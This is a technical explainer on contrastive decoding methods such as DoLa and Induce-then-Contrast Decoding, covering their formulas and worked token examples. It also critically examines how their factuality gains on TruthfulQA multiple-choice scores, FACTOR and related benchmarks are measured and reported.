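# Measuring factuality gains from contrastive decoding on TruthfulQA, FActScore and similar benchmarks

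## How contrastive decoding works and how its factuality gains are claimed

Contrastive decoding is a family of methods for choosing the next word when a language model writes text. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue, and ordinarily the choice of each word depends only on those predictions. Contrastive decoding adds a second, weaker or deliberately unreliable predictor and favours words that are much more probable under the main model than under the second. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to make long machine-written passages more fluent and coherent.

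Other researchers soon applied the idea to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent but false or unsupported statements. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, reported gains of 12 to 17 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, used another version of the method to bring two open 7-billion-parameter models roughly level with ChatGPT and GPT-4 on one of TruthfulQA's scores. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports higher TruthfulQA scores from a newer variant, though on another benchmark the contrast made one small model, Gemma-2-2B, perform worse. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned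 LLMs*, concluded that the reported gains shrink substantially under strict evaluation. It is still unclear how much of the increase in scores reflects better factual accuracy.

### Next-token probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

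$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. A decoding method is the rule for choosing a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding, the usual baseline in papers on factuality, always picks the most probable token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next position. The main alternative, sampling, draws a token at random according to the probabilities.

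Greedy decoding can produce false statements because it always picks the most probable token, and the text the model learned from often contains errors. If a model gives a popular error a probability of 0.45 and the truth 0.40, greedy decoding outputs the error every time. The case for contrastive decoding as a factuality method rests on situations like this one, where the right answer is already near the top and a small change in scores can move it into first place. The method helps much less when the model never learned the fact. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that DoLa cannot correct misinformation that a model acquired in training.

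The probabilities also depend on which stages of training the model has had. A base model has only learned to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on example requests with suitable responses. A preference-tuned model has had one more stage of training, which favours the responses that humans or other AI systems preferred when comparing them. The chat versions of Llama 2, Meta's open model family and the main test bed for Zhang and colleagues, had both instruction tuning and preference tuning. The original LLaMA models in the DoLa experiments are base models.

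### The contrast formula and the plausibility constraint

Write $p$ for the main model's probabilities and $q$ for those of the weaker or less truthful predictor. Every token then gets a contrast score:

$$s(v) = \log p(v) - \log q(v) = \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The score is positive when the main model gives the token more probability than the weak predictor does, and negative when it gives less. The simplest version of the method, described in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022), picks the token with the highest score at each step. Li and colleagues instead used beam search, which keeps the five best partial texts and extends them in parallel. Some papers describe the operation as subtracting logits, which gives the same ranking because a log-probability is the logit minus a constant that all tokens share. Zhang and colleagues weight the main model's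 term by $\beta$, using $\beta \log p(v) - \log q(v)$, so a larger $\beta$ gives the main model more influence on the result.

This formula is close to unusable on its own, because a ratio doesn't reflect how small the two probabilities are. In a real example from Li and colleagues, the sensible next token was the year "1961". The token "NetMessage" had a probability of only about $3 \times 10^{-9}$ under their large model and $8 \times 10^{-14}$ under their small one, yet its contrast score of 10.6 was the highest of any token. The formula also penalizes tokens that both models find easy to predict. After "unic", both models give the ending "orn" a probability near 0.99, so the ratio is almost exactly one and the score is almost zero, lower than that of some bad continuations.

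The plausibility constraint deals with both problems. It admits only the tokens whose probability under the main model reaches a set fraction $\alpha$ of the top token's probability:

$$V = \{\, v : p(v) \ge \alpha \cdot \max_w p(w) \,\}$$

Every token outside this set gets a score of minus infinity. The usual value of $\alpha$ is 0.1. The cut-off rises with the main model's confidence. When the top token has a probability of 0.99, another token would need at least 0.099 to pass, but the rest of the vocabulary shares only 0.01, so the contrast has no effect. When the top token has only 0.20, as many as 41 tokens could pass, and the contrast determines how they rank. Without the constraint, Li and colleagues found that the score on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text (1 is the maximum), fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

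The constraint causes a problem on multiple-choice tests, where the method scores answers whose wording is fixed. A single token below the threshold would give the whole answer a score of minus infinity, so Chuang and colleagues replaced minus infinity with −1,000. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0 on TruthfulQA, which switches the constraint off, and to 0.1 when their models wrote biographies. The rule used to score multiple-choice answers therefore differs somewhat from the one used to generate text.

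### Where the weaker predictions come from

In the original two-model contrast, $q$ comes from a much smaller model of the same family. Li and colleagues paired OPT-13B (13 billion parameters) with OPT-125M (125 million). They reasoned that repetition, topic drift and similar failures are more common in small models, so subtracting the small model removes them. They mentioned factual knowledge as something a large model has and a small one lacks, but they measured fluency, coherence and diversity.

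It is doubtful that the same reasoning applies to misconceptions. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) found that larger models were generally less truthful on its questions. The largest GPT-Neo/J model, for example, was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The paper's preferred explanation is that larger models learn popular errors better. If that holds for a given pair of models, the subtraction could push the larger model further toward the misconception. A smaller model is therefore not necessarily less truthful, although it sometimes is. In the DoLa experiments, the 13-billion and 33-billion-parameter LLaMA models did better than the 7-billion one under ordinary decoding.

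DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) contrasts predictions from different layers of a single model, so it needs no second model. The model is a stack of layers, 32 in LLaMA-7B, each of which revises an internal representation of the text. Normally only the last layer's output goes through the final step that produces logits. Chuang and colleagues also apply that step to earlier layers, which gives a provisional next-token prediction at each one. They then contrast the last layer's prediction with an earlier layer's, under the same plausibility constraint. Their example is the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" keeps a similar probability throughout the layers, presumably because it is grammatical and plausible, while the correct answer, "Olympia", gains probability in the later layers. Dividing the last layer's probabilities by the earlier layer's therefore favours "Olympia".

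The earlier layer is not fixed. At every token, DoLa selects the candidate layer whose prediction diverges most from the last layer's. The yardstick is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio between two distributions, and the whole expression is zero when the two predictions agree exactly. Chuang and colleagues measured this quantity in LLaMA-7B as it answered a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. The divergence stayed high into the last layers for the name "Wole Soyinka" and the year 1986, but was already tiny from the middle layers on for words such as "was" and "the" and for words copied from the question. They interpret this as a sign that the late layers add factual knowledge.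 The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one example and a further quantitative check in an appendix, and a late change of prediction could have other causes.

DoLa takes its candidate layers from one block of the model, which for LLaMA-7B is either the lower or the upper half. Chuang and colleagues chose the block by validation, using one half of a benchmark to set it for the other half. Upper layers worked better on TruthfulQA, and lower layers on the longer passages of FACTOR, described below. When the model writes text, DoLa also applies a repetition penalty, because the contrast alone sometimes made the model repeat earlier sentences. DoLa lengthened generation time by only 1% to 8%.

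Induce-then-Contrast Decoding (ICD) creates an untruthful predictor in the most direct way, by making a copy of the model hallucinate. Zhang and colleagues fine-tune the copy on false statements or instruct it to fabricate, then subtract its log-probabilities from the original model's. The copy is meant to keep the original's grammar and general competence and differ mainly in its errors, so that the subtraction removes the errors. Running the second model makes each response take about 1.6 times as long.

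Other pairings are possible. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) contrasts a model after instruction training with the same model before it, to isolate what that training added. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar pairing for truthfulness, contrasting a chat model with a base model, and it also raised their scores.

### One token by hand

Suppose a model is answering a question about a common misconception, and only three words matter at the next position. The original model assigns a probability of 0.45 to the false word, 0.40 to the true word and 0.01 to a nonsense word. A copy made to hallucinate assigns them 0.70, 0.15 and 0.001. Both models spread the remaining probability thinly over the rest of the vocabulary.

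| Word | Original $p$ | Hallucinating $q$ | Ratio $p/q$ | Score $\log(p/q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.64 | −0.44 |
| True | 0.40 | 0.15 | 2.67 | 0.98 |
| Nonsense | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10.00 | 2.30 |

Greedy decoding outputs the false word. The contrast alone scores the true word above the false one, but the nonsense word scores above both, for the same reason that "NetMessage" did. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045. The nonsense word's probability is below that, so it is excluded, and the true word has the highest remaining score. Applying softmax to the two remaining scores gives the true word a probability of about 0.81 and the false word about 0.19.

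The weight $\beta$ can partly replace the constraint. With $\beta = 2$, the value Zhang and colleagues used for biographies, each ratio becomes $p^2/q$, which is 0.29 for the false word, 1.07 for the true word and 0.10 for the nonsense word. The true word therefore scores highest even without a threshold.

The method can fail when the probabilities are different. If the original model had given the true word 0.04 instead of 0.40, that word would have missed the threshold and the false one would have been chosen, however low a probability the hallucinating copy gave the true word. The contrast can also replace a correct answer with a false one. For example, the original model might give the true word 0.60 and a false word 0.20 on another question, while the hallucinating copy favours a third answer and gives those two words 0.50 and 0.05. The ratios are then 1.2 for the true word and 4 for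 the false one. Both words pass the threshold of 0.06, so the contrast picks the false word, whereas greedy decoding would have picked the true one. Because the formula doesn't refer to truth, it helps only to the extent that the words the weak predictor overrates are mostly false, which can only be established by measurement.

### The benchmarks behind the claims

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues wrote the questions so that some people would answer them wrongly because of a false belief. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. The main task is to write an answer, but many papers on contrastive decoding report scores from an additional multiple-choice task.

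FACTOR tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a true sentence than to near-copies that contain an error. For each example, Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, took a passage from a document, kept the next sentence as the true completion, and had InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, write three false versions with small edits, such as changing 1985 to 1987. The set has 2,994 examples from Wikipedia, 1,036 from news articles and 236 from expert question answering.

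*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can recognize hallucinations. It contains 35,000 samples. ChatGPT wrote 30,000 of them on request as plausible but false outputs for question answering, dialogue and summarization. The other 5,000 are real ChatGPT responses that human annotators checked. The contrastive decoding method ICD also uses false answers from HaluEval to train its hallucinating model.

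FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, grades longer text. A model writes a short biography, an automatic procedure splits it into small claims, and the score reflects how many of those claims a reference source such as Wikipedia supports. Zhang and colleagues tested ICD on biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia entries and reported that the score rose from 63.8 to 66.3, a far smaller gain than ICD produced on TruthfulQA.

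### The argument under test

A typical paper shows one or more of these scores rising and concludes that the method makes models more factual. At its best the change is easy to recognize. Asked when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, LLaMA-33B answered July 4, 1776 under greedy decoding and August 2, 1776, the correct date, under DoLa. Getting from a table of scores to the general conclusion takes several further assumptions, which the papers mostly leave implicit:

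1. The score tracks what the model writes, so that a higher score goes with fewer false statements in its own text.
2. The rise does not come from refusals or from a change of style.
3. The grader, whether a person, a judge model or an answer key, is right about which answers are true.
4. The contrast causes the rise, and not some other change that came with it.
5. The rise holds for the models that people use.
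6. Therefore, contrastive decoding makes models more factual.

The importance of each premise depends on the benchmark. Multiple-choice scores allow no refusals and use no judge model, so they depend mostly on premise 1. Most of the existing support for that premise comes from comparisons between models. Muhlgay and colleagues, for example, took two models that FACTOR and a rival measure ranked in opposite orders and had people annotate text from both. FACTOR's ranking matched the annotations better. This is good evidence that FACTOR can identify the more factual of two models under ordinary decoding, but it is weaker evidence about contrastive decoding, which directly changes the probabilities used to compute the score. A method could make the listed false answers less probable without much changing the text the model generates.

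With generated answers, the difficulty lies in premises 2 and 3 instead. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. They note that a model answering "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful by this definition, so they score informativeness separately. A person or an automated judge must also decide what is true, and even the benchmark's answer key is open to dispute. An outside checker who saw one true and one false reference answer for each of 100 questions disagreed with the key on 7% of them, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of those disagreements were the checker's mistakes. An error rate of this size matters little when two models are 30 points apart, but it matters more when the claimed gain from a decoding method is only 3 points.

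Testing premise 4 requires a baseline that includes all of a method's other changes but not the contrast. Contrastive methods usually add a plausibility constraint, perhaps a repetition penalty, layers or weights tuned on validation data and, for ICD, thousands of additional training examples. Any of these might raise a score by itself. Chuang and colleagues ran one useful check by contrasting with randomly selected layers, which did worse than ordinary decoding. The choice of layer therefore matters for DoLa, but the check cannot show that the chosen layers work by bringing out facts.

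Premise 5 needs its own evidence because the models people use have changed a great deal since the first of these results. In the DoLa experiments, LLaMA-7B, a base model, gave answers that were both truthful and informative 26.9% of the time. Using a different grader, Sun measured 61% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 76% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under greedy decoding, which leaves a decoding method fewer errors to correct. When Sun tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 100 questions, a reimplementation of DoLa and a two-model contrast both scored slightly below greedy decoding, but the margins were too small to mean much with so few questions. All these methods also need the full set of next-token probabilities, so they can't be used on proprietary models that don't reveal them, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work.

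## Multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA's multiple-choice test uses only next-token probabilities, because the model doesn't write an answer. For each question, researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer in a list of true and false reference answers. Lin and colleagues added the test as a quick, reproducible companion to their main task, in which the model writes its own answers. The test produces three scores, MC1, MC2 and MC3.

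### How the three scores work

The model receives a fixed prompt of trivia questions with answers, then the TruthfulQA question, then one reference answer. An evaluation script looks up the probability that the model gave to each token of that answer and adds up the logarithms:

$$S(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ stands for the prompt and the question, and $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the tokens of the answer. The script scores each reference answer separately, so the model never receives the options side by side. Every log-probability is zero or negative, so an extra token can't raise the total, and long answers tend to score lower than short ones. To test a contrastive method, researchers replace the log-probability with the contrast score. The baseline is the sum of the ordinary log-probabilities. Papers often label it "greedy" in these tables, although it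 involves no decoding.

MC1 is 1 if the answer that the benchmark marks as best outscores every false answer, and 0 otherwise. MC3 is the share of the true answers that outscore every false answer. MC2 is the share of the total probability that goes to true answers. With $T$ for the set of true answers and $F$ for the set of false ones:

$$\mathrm{MC2} = \frac{\sum_{a \in T} e^{S(a)}}{\sum_{a \in T} e^{S(a)} + \sum_{a \in F} e^{S(a)}}$$

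Papers report each score as a percentage, averaged over all questions. Lin and colleagues define only MC2 in their paper, and the other two scores came into use alongside it. The definitions are not always consistent. For example, Zhang and colleagues describe MC2 as whether the true answers together get more probability than the false ones, which would make it a yes-or-no score like MC1.

Some evaluation tools use the same name for a different test. EvalScope's *truthful qa* documents a prompt that lists all the options and tells the model to reply with a single letter, though the toolkit still labels the result "mc1". One sample question asks for the smallest country with an area of at least one square mile, and the false options include Vatican City, Monaco and the United States. A model that sees this list can compare the options and rule some out. It also produces only a letter, so the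 length and wording of an answer no longer enter its score token by token. In both versions, a model might guess from surface cues in the options. In response to this concern, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* introduces a revised set for TruthfulQA. The contrastive decoding results below all come from scoring each answer separately.

### MC2 depends on the scale of the scores

Suppose a question has two true answers with scores of −10 and −12 and two false ones with scores of −9 and −13, and the benchmark marks the first true answer as best. A false answer has the highest score, so MC1 and MC3 are both 0. For MC2, the true answers have a combined probability of about $5.2 \times 10^{-5}$ out of a total of $17.7 \times 10^{-5}$, which is 29%. Now multiply every score by the same number:

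| Scores | True | True | False | False | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −10 | −12 | −9 | −13 | 0 | 29% | 0 |
| Halved | −5 | −6 | −4.5 | −6.5 | 0 | 42% | 0 |
| Doubled | −20 | −24 | −18 | −26 | 0 | 12% | 0 |

The ranking is the same in all three rows, but MC2 ranges from 12% to 42% because it takes the exponential of each score. The top false answer gets 2.7 times the weight of the better true one when it leads by one point, but only 1.6 times when it leads by half a point. If the scores shrank to zero, every answer would have the same weight and MC2 would equal the share of true answers on the list, here 50%.

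Halving the log-probabilities would not change the model's output under greedy decoding, because the most probable token would stay the same. MC2 can therefore rise from a change of scale alone. Under Zhang and colleagues' yes-or-no reading, the question would count as a failure in every row.

This matters for contrastive decoding because a contrast score is on a different scale from a log-probability. Where two predictors mostly agree, the log of their ratio is close to zero, so the scores of different answers may be compressed into a narrower range. Compression tends to raise MC2 on questions where a false answer scores highest and lower it where a true answer does. Under ordinary scoring, LLaMA-7B ranked the best answer above the false ones on only about a quarter of the questions, so compression would probably raise its MC2 overall.

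### DoLa on the original LLaMA models

Chuang and colleagues reported all three scores for four sizes of LLaMA, under ordinary scoring and then with DoLa:

| Model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 19.2 → 32.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 20.8 → 34.8 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 24.2 → 34.0 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 22.7 → 34.3 |

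MC1 changes by +6.6 points on the 7B model and by +0.6, −1.2 and +0.3 points on the larger models, while MC2 rises by 13 to 23 points. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the MC1 gain on the 7B model is about 54 questions. That is unlikely to be luck, because the gain would be about 2.5 times its standard error even if the model got no question right under both ordinary scoring and DoLa. On the larger models, the changes are roughly five questions gained, ten lost and two or three gained. These are all smaller than the standard error of a single MC1 score near 30%, which is about 1.6 points.

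On three of the four models, the best answer was about as likely to outscore the false ones with DoLa as without it. The MC2 scores alone would give a very different impression.

MC3 rises by 10 to 14 points. A uniform change of scale can't explain this gain, because MC3 depends only on how the answers rank. The gain seems to come mostly from true answers other than the best one. Under ordinary scoring, MC1 is higher than MC3 on every model, so the best answer outranks the false ones more often than the average true answer does. With DoLa, MC3 is higher than MC1 on the 13B, 33B and 65B models. More of the other true answers now outrank the false ones, but the best answer does so about as often as before. If DoLa simply brought out the relevant fact, one would expect the best answer to benefit too.

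Tuning probably explains only a little of this. Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA for models whose prompts and settings nobody had tuned on its questions. Chuang and colleagues did tune on them, using MC3 scores to choose the block of layers for the contrast. But they had only two to four blocks to choose from, and both halves of the questions led to the same choice, so there was little room for overfitting.

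### The effect of leaving out softmax

The formula for DoLa ends with a softmax, which turns the contrast scores back into probabilities. Chuang and colleagues left this step out for the TruthfulQA multiple-choice test, and only for that test. They explain in an appendix that the scores were even better without it, and that they did not see the same effect on other datasets. The appendix gives both versions for LLaMA-7B:

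| LLaMA-7B | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring | 25.6 | 40.6 | 19.2 |
| DoLa with softmax | 31.9 | 52.2 | 28.2 |
| DoLa without softmax | 32.2 | 63.8 | 32.1 |

Putting the softmax back removes 11.6 of the 23.2 points that MC2 gained, 3.9 of MC3's 12.9 and only 0.3 of MC1's 6.6. Chuang and colleagues point out that both versions score far above ordinary scoring. But the MC2 gain, the largest in the comparison, comes as much from leaving out the softmax as from the contrast itself, and they chose to leave it out after seeing which version scored higher on the benchmark.

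It may seem odd that the step matters at all. Softmax changes the score of each admitted token to

$$\log \hat{p}(v) = s(v) - \log Z_t, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{w \in V} \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

where $V$ is the set of tokens that pass the plausibility constraint at position $t$. In the earlier example of a true and a false word with contrast scores of 0.98 and −0.44, $Z_t$ is 3.31, and softmax lowers both scores by 1.20. The gap between the words stays the same, so greedy decoding picks the same word with or without softmax. A multiple-choice script, however, adds up scores over a whole answer. After the first word or two the answers differ, so they pass through different positions with different values of $Z_t$, and the corrections no longer cancel out.

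Omitting the softmax also changes how answer length affects the score. A log-probability cannot be above zero, but a contrast score without softmax often is, so an extra token can raise an answer's total. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the weak predictor gave the same probability to every token in a vocabulary of 32,000. Subtracting its log-probabilities would add 10.4 to every token's score, and greedy decoding would produce the same text as before. But a reference answer five tokens longer than another would gain 52 points relative to it. With softmax, the added constant would cancel out.

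No real layer is quite that uninformative, but the word-embedding layer comes fairly close. It precedes any layer that combines a word with its context, so a prediction from it depends on the latest token alone. Chuang and colleagues tested a variant of DoLa that contrasts the final layer with only this one. The variant scored 61.7, 62.3, 61.1 and 63.6 on MC2 for the four models, about nine-tenths of DoLa's full gain in each case. Chuang and colleagues correctly present these scores as falling short of DoLa's. The scores also suggest that little of the MC2 gain comes from selecting a layer with plausible but less factual predictions, which is DoLa's reason for selecting layers.

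The models' MC2 scores are also strikingly similar after the contrast. They range from 40.6 to 49.5 under ordinary scoring, but every model scores between 61 and 65 with DoLa, the embedding variant and a third variant that considers all the early layers. The larger models know more, so a method that brings out knowledge should presumably give them higher scores than the smaller ones. Such similar scores look more like the result of a new scoring rule.

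There is some evidence against this interpretation. The two-model contrast barely changed MC2 in the same experiments, with scores of 41.0, 51.8 and 47.0 on the 13B, 33B and 65B models. DoLa didn't raise MC2 on the older, 335-million-parameter GPT-2 Medium either, where it went from 41.9 to 41.4. Subtracting a second predictor therefore doesn't automatically raise MC2. The two-model contrast may have been scored differently from DoLa, though, because the appendix mentions leaving out softmax only for DoLa.

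The comparison with and without softmax covers only the 7B model. If half of the MC2 gain on LLaMA-33B also depended on whether softmax is applied, that model would still gain about 6 points of MC2, with a small fall in MC1.

It is hard to tell from later papers whether they kept the unnormalised setting. Zhang and colleagues write their method with a softmax at the end, but so do Chuang and colleagues, who leave it out when computing TruthfulQA scores. So we can't tell from the formula for choosing tokens which numbers a scoring script adds up. The question still matters because the scores remain in use. Google Research's *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* again compares a newer decoding method with DoLa on MC1, MC2, MC3 and FACTOR, using models from the GPT-OSS, Mistral and Gemma families.

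### The floor of −1000

The plausibility constraint has its own effect on these scores. Chuang and colleagues' substitute for minus infinity, a score of −1000 for each excluded token, is still so low that it usually decides the result. Consider three answers:

| Answer | Sum over admitted tokens | Excluded tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 6 | 1 | −994 |
| False A | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| False B | 2 | 2 | −1,998 |

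The contrast gives the true answer 9 points more than the first false one, but the true answer's total score is still 991 points lower. Its share of MC2 is $e^{-991}$, which is effectively zero. The number of excluded tokens in each answer effectively determines the ranking, and the contrast matters only between answers with the same number.

Exclusion may well be common, because the people who wrote the reference answers were not trying to match the model's phrasing. If one token in ten fell below the threshold, independently of the others, 65% of ten-token answers would contain at least one such token. Longer answers are more likely to contain one, so the threshold puts them at a disadvantage, whereas leaving out softmax can favour them. The net effect will depend on the model and on the lengths of the true and false answers, and breaking the results down by answer length would help to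 show it.

The number of excluded tokens depends only on the main model's probabilities. A DoLa score on this test therefore combines a rough measure of how probable the wording is under the main model with a finer measure based on the contrast, and separating the two requires an ablation of the constraint. Other methods have a similar rule. For example, *SLED* (2024), which also uses a model's earlier layers, gives a very low fixed value to every token outside the top few.

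### DoLa on later models

Zhang and colleagues ran DoLa on Llama-2-7B-Chat as a baseline for ICD, which did much better on all three scores. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LayerCake*, ran it on two sizes of Llama 2 and on Llama 3. In these reruns MC1 fell on all four models:

| Rerun by | Model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 37.6 → 33.0 | 54.6 → 60.8 | 28.1 → 29.5 |
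| Wu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 34.2 → 33.4 | 60.4 → 64.2 | 32.6 → 31.3 |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama-2-13B | 34.7 → 29.9 | 64.0 → 63.3 | 32.6 → 31.0 |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 34.7 → 34.2 | 64.1 → 64.6 | 33.3 → 32.9 |

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, DoLa worsened MC1 by 4.7 points but improved MC2 by 6.2, so whether it appears to improve truthfulness depends on the metric. The reruns also did not reproduce the large MC3 gains from the original experiments. MC3 rose by 1.4 points in Zhang and colleagues' rerun and fell slightly in all three of Wu and colleagues'.

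These may not be exact replications. Zhang and colleagues say they follow DoLa in setting $\alpha$ to 0, but Chuang and colleagues report using 0.1. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 turns the constraint off, so the floor is never applied.

The differences between published baselines are harder to explain. Under ordinary scoring, Zhang and colleagues found an MC2 of 43.3 for the base version of Llama-2-7B, while Wu and colleagues report 60.4 for what appears to be the same model. This 17-point gap is larger than DoLa's MC2 gain on LLaMA-33B. Wu and colleagues' scores are also higher by 5.5 points on MC1 and 11.8 on MC3. DoLa produced roughly the same pattern of gains on the original LLaMA-7B (+6.6 on MC1, +23.2 on MC2 and +12.9 on MC3), but here the differences come from how the two groups ran the test, without any contrastive decoding.

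The questions may explain part of the difference. Wu and colleagues' MC1 percentages all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 790, but not out of the original 817. Removing 27 questions could not alone shift an average by 17 points, so the reference answers, the prompt or the scoring script may also differ. Whatever the cause, comparing a contrastive method's MC2 with a baseline from another paper is of little use. Where Wu and colleagues measured both under the same conditions, and the baseline was already above 60, DoLa's gain was at most 3.8 points.

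### Is MC2 the steadier score?

Chuang and colleagues attribute the fall in MC1 on LLaMA-33B to the metric itself. They argue that MC1 is more sensitive to fluctuations because it is "winner takes all", while MC2 and MC3 are relatively more stable because they average over all the true and false answers.

If the best answer scores just below the top false answer, a tiny change in the model's probabilities can switch MC1 from 0 to 1 but will change MC2 only slightly. A graded score also tends to vary less from one sample of questions to another, so it can detect smaller differences between two methods.

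But noise is a poor explanation for DoLa's results as a whole, because it should raise MC1 about as often as it lowers it. The average change over the three larger LLaMA models is −0.1 points. If DoLa's true effect were 6 points on each, noise would have had to cancel nearly all of it three times. All four later reruns show a slight or clear drop.

The argument also conflates two kinds of stability. MC2 changes little when the scores shift slightly at random, but it can change a lot when their scale changes, as is likely when log-ratios replace log-probabilities. Wu and colleagues' own method provides another example of MC1 and MC2 diverging. It contrasts a model with a copy of itself in which they block attention to punctuation or content words, so that the affected layers cannot draw on those words. One version blocked attention only to content words in the question, and another also blocked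 attention to content words in the answer so far. When they applied the block to the first five layers, the wider version scored lower than the narrower one on MC1 (31.0 against 33.5) but higher on MC2 (60.1 against 49.3).

MC3 takes every true answer into account, which is most of what Chuang and colleagues want from MC2, and it does not change when all scores are multiplied by the same constant. The original DoLa results are better on MC3 than on MC1. With softmax restored, LLaMA-7B still gained 9 points of MC3, so the contrast did change the ranking in favour of true answers. That gain has not carried over to Llama 2 and Llama 3. A check on MC2 that takes little compute would be to multiply the ordinary scores by a constant chosen on half of the questions, then measure how much of the reported gain the rescaled baseline matches on the other half.

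None of the three scores reliably predicts how well a model does when it writes its own answers. In Chuang and colleagues' tests on LLaMA-33B, DoLa lowered MC1 but raised the score for generated answers by 17 points.

### FACTOR

FACTOR avoids the problem of scale. Only the ranking of the four completions counts, and a model that guessed would be right 25% of the time. Chuang and colleagues used two of its three subsets:

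| Model | News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 58.3 → 62.0 | 58.6 → 62.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 61.1 → 62.5 | 62.6 → 66.2 |
| LLaMA-33B | 63.8 → 65.4 | 69.5 → 70.3 |
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 → 66.2 | 72.2 → 72.4 |

Chuang and colleagues summarize the gains as 2% to 4%, but in the table they range from 0.2 to 3.7 points, and four of the eight are below 2. The gains of 3.6 points on Wikipedia for the two smaller models are solid, given nearly 3,000 examples and a standard error of about 0.9 points for each score. The Wikipedia gain almost disappears on the larger models, and for LLaMA-33B the two-model contrast scored 71.3, higher than DoLa. The gains are small compared with the MC2 results, but all are positive, and they are better evidence than MC2 that DoLa ranks true statements higher.

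The control with randomly selected layers supports that case on most of the models. On LLaMA-13B, random layers cut the scores by more than 7 points. But on LLaMA-7B, they raised the News score by 1.7 points and the Wikipedia score by 1.0, so some of the 7B gain doesn't depend on which layers DoLa picks.

The failures are harder to explain. On GPT-2 Medium, DoLa lowered the News score from 41.0 to 22.2 and the Wikipedia score from 31.6 to 20.9. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that small models don't learn enough facts for their layers to differ much. That would explain a lack of improvement, but not scores below the 25% expected from guessing. The Wikipedia score is about five standard errors below that level, so DoLa was systematically favouring the altered sentences.

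Wu and colleagues found similar drops for larger models on the remaining subset, the small one from expert question answering. DoLa reduced the score from 63.6 to 47.0 on Llama-2-7B, from 67.8 to 44.9 on Llama-2-13B and from 67.0 to 55.5 on Llama-3-8B. Even with so few examples, these drops are too large to be noise. They also tested HellaSwag, where a model must pick the most plausible continuation of a passage. DoLa lowered Llama-2-13B's score from 79.1 to 49.2, but lowered Llama-2-7B's by only about a point and left Llama-3-8B's unchanged. This variation suggests that settings such as the range of layers matter a great deal, and that a range that works for one model and test can sharply lower scores on another.

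## Contrast with a model trained to hallucinate

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, DoLa lowered MC1 by 4.7 points, while Induce-then-Contrast Decoding (ICD) raised it by 8.7. ICD also raised MC3 by 13 points. Both scores depend only on how the answers rank, so a change of scale can't explain ICD's gains, though it might explain some of DoLa's. Part of ICD's gain probably comes from subtracting falsehoods that the second model has learned to state, but a good share seems to come from elsewhere.

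### How ICD builds its second model

Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 questions from HaluEval, each with a false answer that ChatGPT had made from a true one, and fine-tuned a copy of a language model to produce those answers. Fine-tuning looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the model's weights $\theta$ that makes the false answers as probable as possible:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(o_i \mid s_i, u_i;\, \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

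Here $s_i$ is a general instruction to the model, $u_i$ is the question and $o_i$ is the false answer. The model was fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to some of the weight matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training ran for five passes through the data in batches of 256, or about 200 updates.

This objective trains the model to imitate the answers without marking them as false. The model therefore learns whatever they have in common, which could include their length, phrasing and level of detail as well as their errors.

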